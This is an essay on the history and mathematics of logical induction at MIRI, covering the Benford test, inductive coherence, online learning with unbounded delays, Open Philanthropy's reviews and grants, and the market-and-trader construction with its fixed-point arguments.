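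The problem is that the method selects programs for getting all their answers right together. Garrabrant's example is the sentence tₙ, "A(n) begins with a 1 if and only if A(A(n)) begins with a 1". With p = 0.301, its probability should be p² + (1 − p)², or about 0.58. Suppose a program has to answer tₙ before it can compute either digit, and guesses that tₙ is true. Much later, when it has computed that A(n) begins with a 1, it has to say whether A(A(n)) does too. Only "yes" fits its earlier guess. That answer is right if the guess was right, and if the guess was wrong, the method will reject the program anyway. The surviving programs therefore answer "yes" about 58% of the time when A(n) begins with a 1 and about 42% of the time when it doesn't, although the right figure is 30% in both cases.

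Demski objected in the comments that a program might already have stored an answer about A(n) when it reached tₙ, which would change the figures. Garrabrant fixed the example by assuming that the method was given only the two relevant kinds of sentence, tₙ and those about A(A(n)). Demski agreed that this version worked. Neither had a proof for the full list of logical sentences, but Garrabrant believed that any method that scores whole programs by their correct answers would fail in the same way.

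### The first algorithm that passed

The algorithm that Garrabrant found in March 2015 looks for a suitable reference class. A class here is a set of sentences that a short, fast program X recognizes and that includes the current sentence. One could simply take the frequency of truths among the members whose truth is already settled. But the class may contain a recognizable part in which the frequency is quite different, so the algorithm also runs through challengers, programs Y that pick out such parts. It gives each candidate probability P the score

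B(X, Y, P) = max( K(X), |F − P| · √Q / (K(Y) · √(log log Q)) ),

where K is a program's length in bits, Q is roughly the number of settled sentences that both X and Y accept, and F is the fraction of those that are true. The score is high if the class is complicated, or if a simple challenger has found a part whose frequency differs from P by more than chance would explain. For each challenger the algorithm takes the class with the lowest score. It then outputs the P for which the most damaging challenger does the least damage.

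To see why this works, suppose the current sentence belongs to an irreducible pattern with probability p, and a program Z recognizes the pattern. If P is close to p, using Z as the class keeps the score below a fixed bound against any challenger. If P differs from p by some amount ε, Z can act as the challenger instead. Only finitely many classes are simple enough to stay under the bound. In each of them, the sentences that Z accepts are true with a frequency near p, so the score eventually exceeds the bound as more cases are settled. For late enough sentences, the algorithm must therefore choose a P within ε of p.

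This algorithm assigns each sentence only one probability, on the day its turn comes, so there is no sequence of probabilities for a single sentence that could have a limit. In their 2015 preprint, Garrabrant and colleagues instead look at ψ, "not not ψ", "not not not not ψ" and so on, which all mean the same thing. Along this sequence the probabilities tend to 1 if ψ is provable and to 0 if it is disprovable. If it is neither, they could not tell whether the probabilities converge at all. They end the preprint by asking whether one method can pass the generalized Benford test and also converge to coherent probabilities on every sentence. Logical induction later did both, and the question was public four months before the walk to work.

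### Experts who abstain and answers that come late

*History of the Development of Logical Induction* only outlines the sleeping-experts algorithm of November 2015. In general, a sleeping-experts forecaster keeps a weight for each of many hypotheses. Each day it averages the predictions of the hypotheses that are awake, and once the answer is known it adjusts only their weights. A hypothesis that gives 0.301 to Benford sentences and sleeps on all others gains weight whenever its rivals do worse on Benford sentences, and it loses no weight on the sentences it sleeps through. The Solomonoff-style method had required every program to answer every question.

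The papers show the same move towards online learning. The October 2015 preprint doesn't discuss learning from experts. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), a shorter version for a conference in July, presents the same algorithm but relates it to work on expert advice, especially on experts who predict only part of a sequence.

Adjusting weights when answers arrive is harder in mathematics, because an answer may come long after the prediction. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) show in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* that regret, the usual measure of success, can be a very poor one under such delays. Regret is the difference between a forecaster's total loss and that of the best available expert. In their example, someone flips a fair coin and asks for one prediction, flips another and asks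 for ten, flips a third and asks for a hundred, and so on. The forecasters learn each result only after making all their predictions about it.

The best prediction is always 0.5, which gives a squared-error loss of 0.25 each time. A rival called the gambler always predicts heads with certainty, so its loss is either 0 or 1. Suppose the first three coins come up tails. After 111 predictions, the gambler has a total loss of 111, and a forecaster that always predicts 0.5 has a total loss of 27.75. If the fourth coin comes up heads, the gambler loses nothing on the thousand predictions about that coin while the forecaster loses another 250, so the gambler takes the lead with the smaller total loss, 111 against 277.75. The lead keeps changing forever. If a second gambler always predicts tails, no forecaster can bring its average regret down to zero. Giving less weight to later predictions doesn't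 solve the problem in general, because the number of predictions per coin can grow even faster.

Their algorithm, EvOp (for "eventually optimal"), compares two forecasters only on a sparse selection of the questions on which they clearly disagree. After choosing one such question, it ignores all the others until that question's answer arrives. This stops the gambler from staking a thousand predictions on one coin. EvOp scores each forecaster by its worst comparison with any rival, with a penalty for appearing late in the list of forecasters, and copies the one with the best score. If some forecaster gives the true probabilities on a subsequence of questions, and the answers there eventually arrive, EvOp's predictions on that subsequence converge to those probabilities.

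This guarantee applies only if one of the forecasters is optimal, and matching the best of an imperfect group remained an open problem. Convergence may also be very slow, and the authors write that calling their bounds weak "is an understatement". They proved the result only for outcomes that are truly random. To extend it to mathematics, they needed a definition of what it means for a fixed sequence to look random to polynomial-time forecasters, and they didn't have a satisfactory one.

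### Why the two solutions did not combine

At first, the two approaches described beliefs differently. Work in Demski's tradition tracked how each sentence's probability changed over time, while the original Benford test used a series of sentences, each with a single probability. Garrabrant removed this obstacle in 2015 by adjusting the framework, but deeper ones remained.

The coherence method keeps or rejects a program's whole list according to whether it is consistent, so it cannot reward a program for being mostly right. A program that denies that any remote digit of π is a 7 is rejected at the first 7, although about nine-tenths of its claims are true. Demski examined a consequence of this in *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior*. Suppose the sentences S(1), S(2), S(3), … record the flips of a coin that comes up "true" 30% of the time. The total weight of the programs that have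 predicted every flip so far shrinks by a roughly constant factor with each new flip, since some of them are wrong each time. Now consider programs that make their first prediction at flip N. No earlier flip could have ruled them out, and their total weight depends only on how many bits it takes to specify N, so it shrinks much more slowly. They eventually outweigh the programs that have been tested, although they have learned nothing about the coin.

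Demski presented this as a sketch with a gap, and soon corrected it. In *Modified Demski Prior Problem Revision* he wrote that the argument makes sense if the observed flips become new axioms, but fails if one updates on them as evidence by Bayes' rule. Digits of π enter the method much as new axioms would, since they follow from the existing axioms. This suggests that the problem does arise in mathematics, though Demski didn't prove it.

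A natural response would be to treat proofs as evidence too, and update on each theorem as it arrives. That has a drawback of its own, which Demski described in *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, a post from between February and May 2016. One of the proofs in it is mainly Garrabrant's. Let P be a computable assignment of probabilities that respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and gives no theorem probability 0, and let φ be a sentence with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Some theorem ψ must then have P(ψ | φ) ≤ 1/2. Otherwise a program could separate the provable sentences from the disprovable ones by checking whether P(ψ | φ) exceeds 1/2, and no program can do that. Since ψ is a theorem, so is "φ implies ψ". After an update on that theorem, the odds of φ are

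P(φ and ψ) / P(not φ) = P(ψ | φ) · P(φ) / P(not φ),

which is at most half of what they were. By choosing more theorems of this kind, someone can push the probability of φ as low as they like without ever telling a lie, and a similar trick pushes it up again. For a sentence that is never settled, this can go on for ever. Demski found the result worrying but not fatal, because the probabilities might still converge when proofs arrive in a more reasonable order, and he later added that someone had found a way around it.

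The frequency methods have the opposite weakness. They learn only from answers that have arrived, so a logical relation between two open questions has no effect on them. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a computation that either halts and outputs 1 or does something else. The probabilities of the two possibilities should sum to roughly 1, but the researchers had no reason to expect this of EvOp. In the paper on inductive coherence, Garrabrant and colleagues likewise saw no reason to expect an inductively coherent method to assign a probability of 10% to the claim that a remote digit of π is a 7. These weaknesses explain why the team might need a new idea rather than more work on either method, though they don't prove that the two methods could not have been merged.

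### The first traces of betting

The earliest dated reference to betting in these documents appears to be the title of a forum post by Demski, "Thoughts on Logical Dutch Book Arguments", stamped 7 February 2016. Garrabrant dates his walk only to February, so it is unclear which came first. The post may have helped lead Garrabrant to think about bets, or Demski, who was among the first to hear of the discovery, may have been responding to it. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, however, Demski cites his Dutch book arguments as support for updating on proofs in a way that one's past self would endorse. That conclusion differs from Garrabrant's, which makes the post look more like a separate line of thought than a reaction to the discovery. Either way, Garrabrant's closest collaborator was thinking about Dutch books in the month of the discovery, which makes it more likely that Dutch books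 contributed to it.

The paper on unbounded delays came out in April, though Garrabrant had probably been writing it since January. It uses the word "gambler" for overconfident forecasters that a good algorithm has to ignore. In logical induction, gamblers became the test that the probabilities have to pass. The two roles are closer than they seem, because the gambler in the coin example gets ahead only by staking ten times as much on each new coin, however much it has already lost. The finite starting wealth in Garrabrant's February idea would stop it by limiting its losses.

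Garrabrant's earlier algorithms had also been moving in this direction. The challengers of March 2015 choose the sentences on which a probability looks wrong. The hypotheses of November choose when to make predictions, and EvOp compares forecasters through direct contests. A gambler does all of this and also has a budget. Given these algorithms, the idea of February 2016 is a shorter step than it appears in the history, though nothing in the documents suggests that anyone had seen before then that gamblers could also enforce coherence.

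### The announcement of April 2016

Garrabrant's dates from 2018 mostly agree with the documents.

| Step | Garrabrant's date | Dated document |
|---|---|---|
| First algorithm to pass the Benford test | March 2015 | Preprint, October 2015 |
| Goal of meeting both requirements at once | May 2015 | Preprint, October 2015 |
| Definition of inductive coherence | July 2015 | Forum post, August 2015 |
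| Proof that the revised Demski prior satisfies it | "A couple months later" | Forum post, 23 August 2015 |
| Sleeping-experts algorithm | November 2015 | None before his history |
| Unifying observation | February 2016 | Logical induction paper, September 2016 |

The preprint also supports Garrabrant's order of events over Soares's, in which the two results came first. The goal of combining the two properties was in print by October 2015, about three months before Garrabrant solved the stronger Benford problem that very likely became the paper on unbounded delays. So the team was looking for a combination before it had both of the results Soares mentions. The only evidence that the goal dates back to May is Garrabrant's memory.

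The public record behind the last row of the table is misleading. On 21 April 2016 Soares announced the two papers in MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems*. He called them perhaps the institute's most significant results of the past year and wrote that the remaining problem was to find a unified set of methods for both tasks. The post ends with the question "Can we get one algorithm that satisfies both properties at once?" By Garrabrant's account, the team had found such an algorithm two months earlier, and everyone at the office knew.

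Garrabrant may have the month wrong, since he had already corrected that date once. But a discovery after 21 April would leave less than five months for work he remembers taking six. The team's indecision about making the theory public is a simpler explanation, because Soares could hardly have announced the problem as solved without revealing that a solution existed. He was literally right that the two papers left the question open and that the two methods were still hard to reconcile, because logical induction had replaced both. But his statement about the remaining problem did not match what the team knew.

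The papers from that spring and summer also suggest that the problem was still open. In April, "Inductive Coherence" said it was unclear how to reconcile its framework with the work on the Benford test, and in July the conference version of the Benford paper described integration with the coherence approaches as "an important next step". These passages may have been written long before they were published, since Garrabrant was already writing up inductive coherence in December 2015. But someone with only the public documents would date the discovery to the late summer of 2016, about half a year too late. For those months, the documents show only the latest date by which the team knew a result. Anyone outside MIRI who took up the announced problem between April and September was working on a question MIRI had already answered.

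## How outside reviewers judged the partial results

In those same months, computer scientists outside MIRI were reading the two papers closely. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, had asked them to assess MIRI's recent work to help it decide how much money to give the institute. The academics among them did not know that MIRI already had a theory that met both papers' requirements, so their reviews are close to a blind test of whether experts could see promise in the partial results.

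### Who reviewed what

MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months, favoring work by newer staff at the funder's request. According to Open Philanthropy, the twelve reviewers were four of its own technical advisers (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) and eight outsiders (seven computer science professors and one graduate student). The papers on inductive coherence and unbounded delays each had two advisers and two outsiders as reviewers. The other submissions were a paper on proof-checking software by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy, and an unpublished result that the outsiders did not see.

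Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) covers the three completed papers. One adviser did not give permission to publish, and each of the two papers that led to logical induction is missing one review, so that adviser probably reviewed both. Each published review rates a single paper.

The outside reviewers had to judge what a paper added to existing knowledge, whether its argument held up, how long someone else would need to derive the results, and how much the results revealed about reasoning well with limited time for deduction. The advisers answered different questions, mostly about whether the work would make advanced AI safer. Nobody had to say what the two papers might lead to together.

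### Inductive coherence

Neither outsider found a mistake in this paper. The theorems seemed correct to the first, who did not see the point of them and wondered, for example, why anyone should care about sequences in which each sentence implies the next. The algorithm needs time doubly exponential in n. Someone who has to act on an early probability can't tell how close it is to the final one, and the reviewer strongly suspected that no program could tell either. It was also unclear what the final value means for a sentence that the axioms leave undecided.

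Much of this criticism, including the complaints about speed and early probabilities, also applies to logical induction, so a reviewer with these standards might have been lukewarm about the finished theory too. Logical induction does answer the objection about arbitrary properties, because it derives its properties from a single requirement. Replying to a similar complaint about speed, Soares wrote that the existing ideals of inductive reasoning can't be computed at all, so he took "doubly exponential" mainly to mean "computable".

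The second outsider was "not extremely impressed" but called the paper's significance largely subjective. This reviewer thought the paper was aiming for a theory that gives "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 7" a probability of about 1/10 and makes the probabilities of the ten possible digits add up to 1. Logical induction does both, but inductive coherence guarantees only the second. The reviewer still read both goals into the paper, which suggests that wanting both took no special insight. It was harder to notice that the obvious ways of getting them conflict.

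The same reviewer asked for natural examples in which the new method does better than older ones. Soares agreed that the paper lacked them and offered one. Peano arithmetic has infinitely many induction axioms. A method that treats them as independent assigns probability zero to all of them being true, so it cannot learn that they are. He wrote that Demski's prior and the simplest way of applying Solomonoff induction to logic both have this problem.

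### Unbounded delays

The paper on delays did worse. One reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive its main results "in a day or two". The other estimated that a postdoc or junior professor who knew the field would need a couple of weeks, and a month or two for a correct write-up. The reviewer of the proof-checking paper guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. Garrabrant's history does not connect that much-admired paper to logical induction.

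These estimates were probably about right. According to the dates in *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, Garrabrant solved the stronger Benford test within a month or two of posing it. But the reviewers were estimating how long the work would take someone already "working on these questions". Garrabrant had needed more than a year to get from the first Benford test to the stronger one, and the review form had no place to include that time.

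The outsider who gave the longer estimate also found gaps in the proof of a central lemma. The proof selects a sequence of predictions to test, and the length of that sequence is random. The reviewer worried that the quantities in the proof might therefore carry information about later outcomes, so an average that the proof takes to be zero might not be zero. The proof also applied a bound for fixed numbers to a random one, and assumed that certain quantities form a Markov chain, in which each step depends only on the one before. The reviewer suspected that all this could be fixed with considerable effort. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax" and reported that Taylor had written clarifications confirming that the quantities depend only on earlier outcomes and do form a Markov chain. He did not mention the bound, for which the reviewer had already suggested a fix.

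The same reviewer asked why the paper did not use the simplest standard method, exponentially weighted averaging. This method averages the forecasters' predictions, giving each forecaster a weight that shrinks exponentially with its total loss. Soares answered that the paper's coin example was designed to make this method fail. After three tails and then a head, the gambler who always predicts heads has a total loss 166.75 lower than that of the forecaster that always predicts 0.5. If each unit of loss multiplies a weight by e⁻⁰·¹, the gambler has e¹⁶·⁶⁷⁵, or about 17 million, times the weight of the better forecaster. The method therefore makes ten thousand near-certain predictions that the fifth coin will be heads, and half the time all of them are wrong. According to Soares, letting the weights decay over time does not help.

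The other outside reviewer objected to the paper's argument against using regret. If one compares expected losses rather than actual ones, the forecaster that always predicts 0.5 has no regret in the coin example, so the standard measure may not need replacing. Soares wrote that he agreed with "pretty much all" of this review. Exponential weighting would still do badly, with an average loss of about 0.5 per question instead of 0.25. The objection is also weaker in mathematics, where a digit of π has only one value, so there are no other outcomes to average over.

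An adviser thought most of the result came from the paper's main assumption. The adviser called it obvious at a high level that if one of the forecasters is already optimal on every kind of question, whatever predicts short computations well will also predict long ones well. Soares defended the result by saying that the algorithm has to handle all computations in one long list and learn to predict the predictable ones, though he admitted that this was a "weird setup".

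Open Philanthropy judged the reviewed work nontrivial but unimpressive, with the notable exception of the proof-checking paper. It compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, partly because its advisers doubted that this kind of research would do much to reduce the risks from AI.

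### What Soares had predicted

Before the papers went out, Nick Beckstead, the program officer who led the investigation, asked MIRI to predict the reviews. Soares sent these probabilities for an external reviewer's verdict.

| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | What the two outsiders wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | Not "particularly interesting"; "not extremely impressed" |
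| Unbounded delays | 35% | 57% | 8% | "Vaguely relevant"; adds "very little to what is already known" |

The reviewers didn't use Soares's labels, but none of the four reviews was favorable enough to count as "good". If the verdicts are independent, his numbers give that outcome a probability of 0.8² × 0.92², or about 54%, so it tells us little about his skill as a forecaster.

He also predicted what the reviewers would say, which is a better test. He expected most readers of the coherence paper to find the mathematics correct but wonder whether it was hard and what it was for, and that is close to what happened. He expected complaints that the delays paper ignored obvious simplifications from online learning, and both an outsider and an adviser made that complaint.

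He was too optimistic elsewhere. He had written that he would be "quite surprised" if anyone called the delays result incorrect, but one outsider found that its validity "cannot be established". He also gave a 45% chance that an adviser would rate the coherence paper as good progress on MIRI's own agenda, and a slightly lower chance for the delays paper. Both published adviser reviews said the paper did little about the problem it was meant to address.

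### The secret result

In the same email, Soares wrote that MIRI found the delays paper exciting mostly in the context of the coherence paper. He thought that someone of Scott Aaronson's caliber would probably get at least a little excited on seeing the two together. In September, he told a reviewer that the relationship between the papers was what made them interesting, and referred back to these "advance predictions".

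They would be impressive if he had made them before anyone knew how to combine the two, but Beckstead's request, to which Soares was replying, already lists a "Secret result (only Paul and Daniel)" that was almost certainly logical induction. Open Philanthropy's account of the grant lists the same four papers as the request and, as the fifth result, unpublished work on "logical induction". It says MIRI presented this work in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, a program officer, and asked for confidentiality while the funder was recruiting external reviewers.

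The email has no date, but the exchange probably took place in spring 2016, because Beckstead wrote that he was about to send the papers out and one of the resulting reviews cites work from that May. Whatever the exact date, the list shows that the theory existed by then, so Soares knew what the pair had led to when he wrote that the value lay in the pair. His forecasts of the reviewers' reactions were real predictions, but his claim about the pair was hindsight. Beckstead knew there was a secret result, so Soares wasn't misleading him, but a reader of the published appendix could easily mistake the claim for foresight.

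If Garrabrant's date of February is right, MIRI's April announcement, which called the separation of the two kinds of good reasoning "the exciting result", was also written after the team had found a way to combine them. The closing question of the October 2015 preprint is better evidence that the team valued the combination before it had one.

### Whether the reviewers could have seen it coming

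One question on the external form did ask reviewers to predict whether the methods and results, or related work, could shed further light on the subject in future. Both outsiders who read the coherence paper left it blank. Of the two who read the delays paper, one said it would take much more work to find out, and the other did not believe that the paper would lead to significant future work. That was the only prediction any of the four made, and it was at least half right. Logical induction did not use the delays paper's algorithm, although the paper solved one of the two problems that Garrabrant was trying to unify.

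One adviser came closer to seeing where progress might come from. This reviewer saw no deep insight in the coherence paper but wrote that it was "perhaps more interesting" that MIRI had a second notion of good reasoning and was struggling to reconcile the two. The adviser was "still not super optimistic" but could imagine this leading to something more exciting. The remark was based on MIRI's April post, so the adviser had probably not seen the secret result. A skeptical expert could therefore recognize the right place to look once MIRI had pointed to it. The adviser who seems to have reviewed both papers was best placed to judge them together, but those reviews are not public.

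The later success does not make the low ratings unreasonable. Most preliminary papers with impractical algorithms and weak bounds lead to little, so a reviewer who predicts this every time will usually be right. Showing that these reviewers lacked foresight would require their ratings of many such papers, including those that led nowhere. They were also rating the content of the papers, while a funder could reasonably have wanted to know whether this team was likely to find a better idea, which is hard to judge from two papers.

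Before the reviews began, Yudkowsky had given a reason to discount reviews like these. He wrote that the techniques that eventually matter will probably have very simple cores, and that a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." The unifying observation fits this description well. But MIRI could have used the same reasoning to dismiss an unimpressed reviewer of any simple result, including a worthless one.

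### How experts received the finished theory

Christiano and Dewey were the first people at Open Philanthropy to see logical induction, and they wrote reviews of it that were not published. The theory did not transform Open Philanthropy's view of MIRI. In its account of the grant, Open Philanthropy wrote that MIRI considered the new result more impressive than its older work, and that Open Philanthropy would remain substantially uncertain about this until it could study a written version. If a presentation of the theory itself left that much doubt, it is not surprising that the partial results failed to impress.

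The paper was better received than the partial results that led to it. In *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)*, in October 2016, MIRI's staff reported the reviewers' low opinion of those results and said that Aaronson thought the paper important and theoretically interesting. Aaronson was likely to admire it, since the team had acknowledged his essay on computational complexity as an influence.

A year later the funder changed its position. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced a grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years, largely because one machine learning researcher had given logical induction a "very positive review." The reviewer was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in the field, including with at least one of the funder's close advisers. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable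 credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. By then it was also less worried that a large grant would look like an outsized endorsement.

MIRI told its supporters in *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) that the funder had "updated favorably about our technical output". Open Philanthropy's own account was more guarded, saying that its advisers' opinions still left it skeptical on balance, but that there was now a more robust case that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". When Open Philanthropy granted about $2.65 million more in 2019, it saw the pros and cons much as before, and a committee set the amount.

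The enthusiastic review remains unpublished and its author anonymous, so outsiders can't tell which part of the theory won the reviewer over. It also can't serve as a second opinion on the same work, because a different person was judging a different and much more complete piece. The academics of 2016 never reported what they thought of the more complete work.

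## The mathematical steps and what each one needed

The reviewers of 2016 had estimated how long a specialist would need to derive each partial result. One can ask the same about logical induction, whose derivation has five steps: seeing that a single requirement about betting covers both of Garrabrant's goals, making traders react smoothly to prices, combining infinitely many traders into one, limiting the traders' computing time, and deriving the theory's other properties. The published proofs show what each step depends on, but the only evidence of how hard each one was to think of is how long the team took and what its members already knew.

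### One requirement for two goals

Garrabrant wanted probabilities that pass the Benford test and are coherent in the limit. A trader can make money from a market that fails either requirement.

Consider claims that some extremely large number begins with a 1, of which 30.1% are true, and suppose the market prices all of them at 40 cents. A trader that sells a share keeps 40 cents if the claim is false and ends up 60 cents down if it is true. On a thousand shares it gains

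699 × $0.40 − 301 × $0.60 = $99,

or 9.9 cents a share on average, without knowing anything about any particular number.

Profiting on average is not enough to exploit the market, because the trader's possible losses must also stay bounded. Suppose the trader sells a share every day, and the answer to day n's claim arrives only on day 2ⁿ. By day 1,000 it has nine answers and 991 open shares. The deductive process has not ruled out that all 991 claims are true, which would cost the trader about $595, and this possible loss keeps growing.

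The remedy is to have at most one share open at a time. The trader then sells on day 1, gets its answer on day 2, sells again, and makes its next sales on days 4, 16 and 65,536. The open share can never cost it more than 60 cents. The settled shares may lose money at first, but the fraction of true claims tends to 30.1%, so their running total is negative on only finitely many days and has a lowest point. The trader makes only five sales in 65,536 days, but the definition of exploitation has no deadline, and the gains eventually exceed any amount. Garrabrant and colleagues had taken a similar precaution in their work on unbounded delays, where the algorithm waits for one answer before it chooses its next question.

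The argument assumes that the 30.1% also holds among the claims the trader picks. The definition of a random-looking sequence therefore requires the same frequency in every selection that a fast program can make, and in the final theory Garrabrant and colleagues extend it to selections that depend on the market's prices. Their trader must also be fast, but checking whether the deductive process has settled a claim can be slow. The trader therefore runs the check for a limited number of steps and treats the claim as open if the check has not finished, so its only possible error is the cautious one of treating a settled claim as open.

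A different kind of trader exploits incoherent prices. Suppose A and B cannot both be true, and the market prices each at 30 cents and "A or B" at 50. The trader sells a share of A and a share of B for 60 cents in total and buys a share of "A or B" for 50. If one of the two is true, it owes a dollar on that share and collects a dollar on "A or B". If neither is true, it owes and collects nothing. It keeps 10 cents in every consistent world, and it can repeat the trade every day as long as the prices stay incoherent.

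This trader has to wait until the deductive process has ruled out that A and B are both true. In a world where both were true, it would owe $2 and collect $1, for a net loss of 90 cents a day. Its program therefore includes a late enough starting day. Nobody needs to be able to work out which day that is, because the proof only requires that such a trader exists. From that day on, its positions cancel out in every plausible world, so it needs no limit on open shares.

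The full proof of limit coherence uses five traders. One holds at most one share at a time and profits from a price that never converges. The other four profit from the different ways the limiting prices could break the laws of probability. A 1964 theorem by the logician Haim Gaifman then guarantees that the limiting prices define a probability distribution over all consistent worlds.

Neither trade was new. The trade in A and B is a Dutch book, and a casino makes its money by the other method, offering odds slightly worse than the true frequencies. Garrabrant saw that one test catches both failures. His earlier methods could not have rewarded the trader in A and B, because they scored forecasters by their accuracy on settled questions, and this trader makes no forecast. Garrabrant and colleagues regard the use of traders that need not make forecasts as a key difference from the usual ways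 of combining expert advice. For example, a trader that notices a price gap between φ and "not not φ" can profit from it without knowing what φ means.

Once someone has proposed the trades, checking them takes little more than arithmetic. The proofs don't show how hard it was to start looking for trades.

### Why orders have to change smoothly

The observation would have been worth little if no market could meet the requirement. Without a further restriction, none can.

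Suppose a trader buys one share of a sentence if the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise. At 49 cents it gains 51 cents if the sentence is true, and at 50 cents it gains 50 cents if the sentence is false. Whatever the price, the trader gains at least 50 cents in one of the two outcomes, so no price is safe for the market.

This is a problem because the trader can win every time on some sentences that refer to the market itself. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a sentence χ that is true exactly if its price is below 50 cents. If the price is below 50 cents, the trader buys and χ is true. Otherwise, the trader sells and χ is false. Given a new sentence of this kind each day and a limit on open shares, the trader would exploit any computable market.

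A trader that orders 0.5 − p shares at price p buys 0.2 shares at 30 cents, sells 0.2 at 70 cents and does nothing at 50 cents, so 50 cents is a safe price. Every continuous strategy for a single sentence has a safe price. If the trader would still buy at $1, then $1 is safe, because a share can never be worth more than $1. If it would still sell at $0, then $0 is safe. Otherwise it buys at $0 and sells at $1, and since its order changes without jumps, the order must be zero at some price in between, and that price is safe.

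The restriction limits traders little. A trader may sell a full share at 40 cents or more, nothing at 35 cents or less, and a proportionate fraction in between, which is enough to profit from a market that prices the Benford claims at 40 cents. The trader in A and B can make its order proportional to the price gap.

The market can also handle χ. In any logical inductor, the prices of a series of such sentences tend to 50 cents, and end up so close to it that no fast trader can tell whether they will be above or below it.

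### Safe prices for many sentences at once

A trader's order for one sentence may depend on the prices of others, as in the trade in A and B, so a market can't set its prices one at a time. Let V be a list of prices for all the sentences the trader deals in, and let T(V)[φ] be the number of shares of φ it buys at those prices, counting sales as negative. Garrabrant and colleagues define the adjustment

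new price of φ = V(φ) + T(V)[φ], cut off at 0 and 1,

which raises the price of whatever the trader buys and lowers the price of whatever it sells. Adding a number of shares to a price is odd, as they remark, but it works. The adjustment is continuous and turns every list of prices between 0 and 1 into another such list. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any map like this leaves at least one list unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only sentences that cost $1, sells only sentences that cost nothing, and leaves the rest alone. It cannot gain in any world.

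Brouwer's theorem guarantees that such prices exist without providing a way to find them. Repeating the adjustment may not work. Let the trader in A and B trade a number of shares equal to the gap

g = V(A) + V(B) − V(A or B).

At prices of 30, 30 and 50 cents, the gap is 10 cents, and the adjustment moves the prices to 20, 20 and 60. The gap is now −20 cents, and the next prices are 40, 40 and 40. The swings grow until the prices alternate forever between (0, 0, 100) and (100, 100, 0), even though prices of 30, 30 and 60 would have been safe from the start.

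The market's program therefore uses brute force, testing possible lists of rational prices one by one. Each test is a finite computation, because the order mentions only finitely many sentences and the program can try every combination of truth values for them. The exact safe prices may be irrational. For example, an order of ½ − p² shares is zero only at p = 1/√2. But because the order is continuous, rational prices near the safe ones leave the trader very little to gain. On day n the program accepts the first list that limits the gain to 2⁻ⁿ dollars in every world, so the trader can gain no more than ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = $1 in total.

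This would have been familiar to a mathematical economist. Economists have used fixed-point theorems since the 1950s to prove that there are prices at which supply meets demand, and a standard proof likewise works by raising the price of whatever is in excess demand. Forecasting researchers had used a closely related argument in 2005.

### What reflective oracles had to do with it

Taylor came to the idea by another route. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) had studied players who can predict each other. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs and each can work out what the other will do, no pair of choices is possible, because whichever player is about to lose would foresee it and switch.

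Their solution uses an oracle, which in the theory of computation is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. An ordinary oracle can't answer every question about programs that consult it, but a reflective oracle O can. Given a program M and a probability p, O answers 1 if M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and 0 if the probability is less than p. If it is exactly p, O may answer at random.

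The random answers prevent paradoxes. Let M be a program that asks the oracle whether M will output 1 with probability greater than one half, and then does the opposite. A definite yes or no would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, M outputs 1 half the time, which is exactly the threshold at which the oracle may answer at random. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes reflective oracles as a very general solution to the paradoxes that arise when agents reason about each other, but one that still has major limitations as a model of rational agents.

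This program M closely resembles the sentence χ, with the probability of an output in place of a price. In both cases a prediction has to agree with something that depends on the prediction, and a definite answer on either side of the threshold makes itself wrong. The existence proofs are also similar. Fallenstein and colleagues define which assignments of answers and output probabilities would be acceptable responses to each possible assignment. They then show that some assignment is an acceptable response to itself. Because an assignment may have many acceptable responses, they use a generalization of Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's from functions to rules that give each point a set of points. The proof takes about a page. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) reuses it almost unchanged, leaving out only a generality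 that its application does not need.

A reflective oracle fills in the jump at the threshold by allowing every answer between 0 and 1 at exactly p, while the continuity condition replaces the jump with a slope. Either method would have worked for logical induction, since Garrabrant and colleagues note that traders could name a set of acceptable orders at each price instead of a single order. At exactly 50 cents, the abrupt trader would then have to accept any order between buying one share and selling one, including no trade. *Market Logic I*, which sets up a similar market, still requires strategies to be "Kakutani (basically: continuous functions)".

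Only six months before Garrabrant's walk, Taylor had coauthored the work on reflective oracles, which used a fixed-point theorem to resolve a similar paradox. She was therefore likely to try the same method again. Others at MIRI could have done so too. Fallenstein was the first author of the same paper, and in November 2015 Garrabrant had noticed that a method of prediction built on reflective oracles could do some of what his sleeping experts did. Taylor's background explains why she saw the solution within hours, but someone else there might still have seen it within weeks.

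### Budgets, and one trader to stand for all

The criterion covers infinitely many traders, so a market must do more than defeat one of them. Adding up all their orders and defeating the total is not enough, because one trader's losses can offset another's gains. If one trader gains a million dollars and another loses two million, the market defeats the total but still loses a million dollars to the first trader.

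Garrabrant and colleagues prevent this by giving each trader a budget of b dollars. If its past trades could already have lost the whole budget in some world that was plausible at the time, it stops trading for good. Otherwise the program shrinks its order by the factor

min over plausible W of 1 / max(1, L(W) / (b + H(W))),

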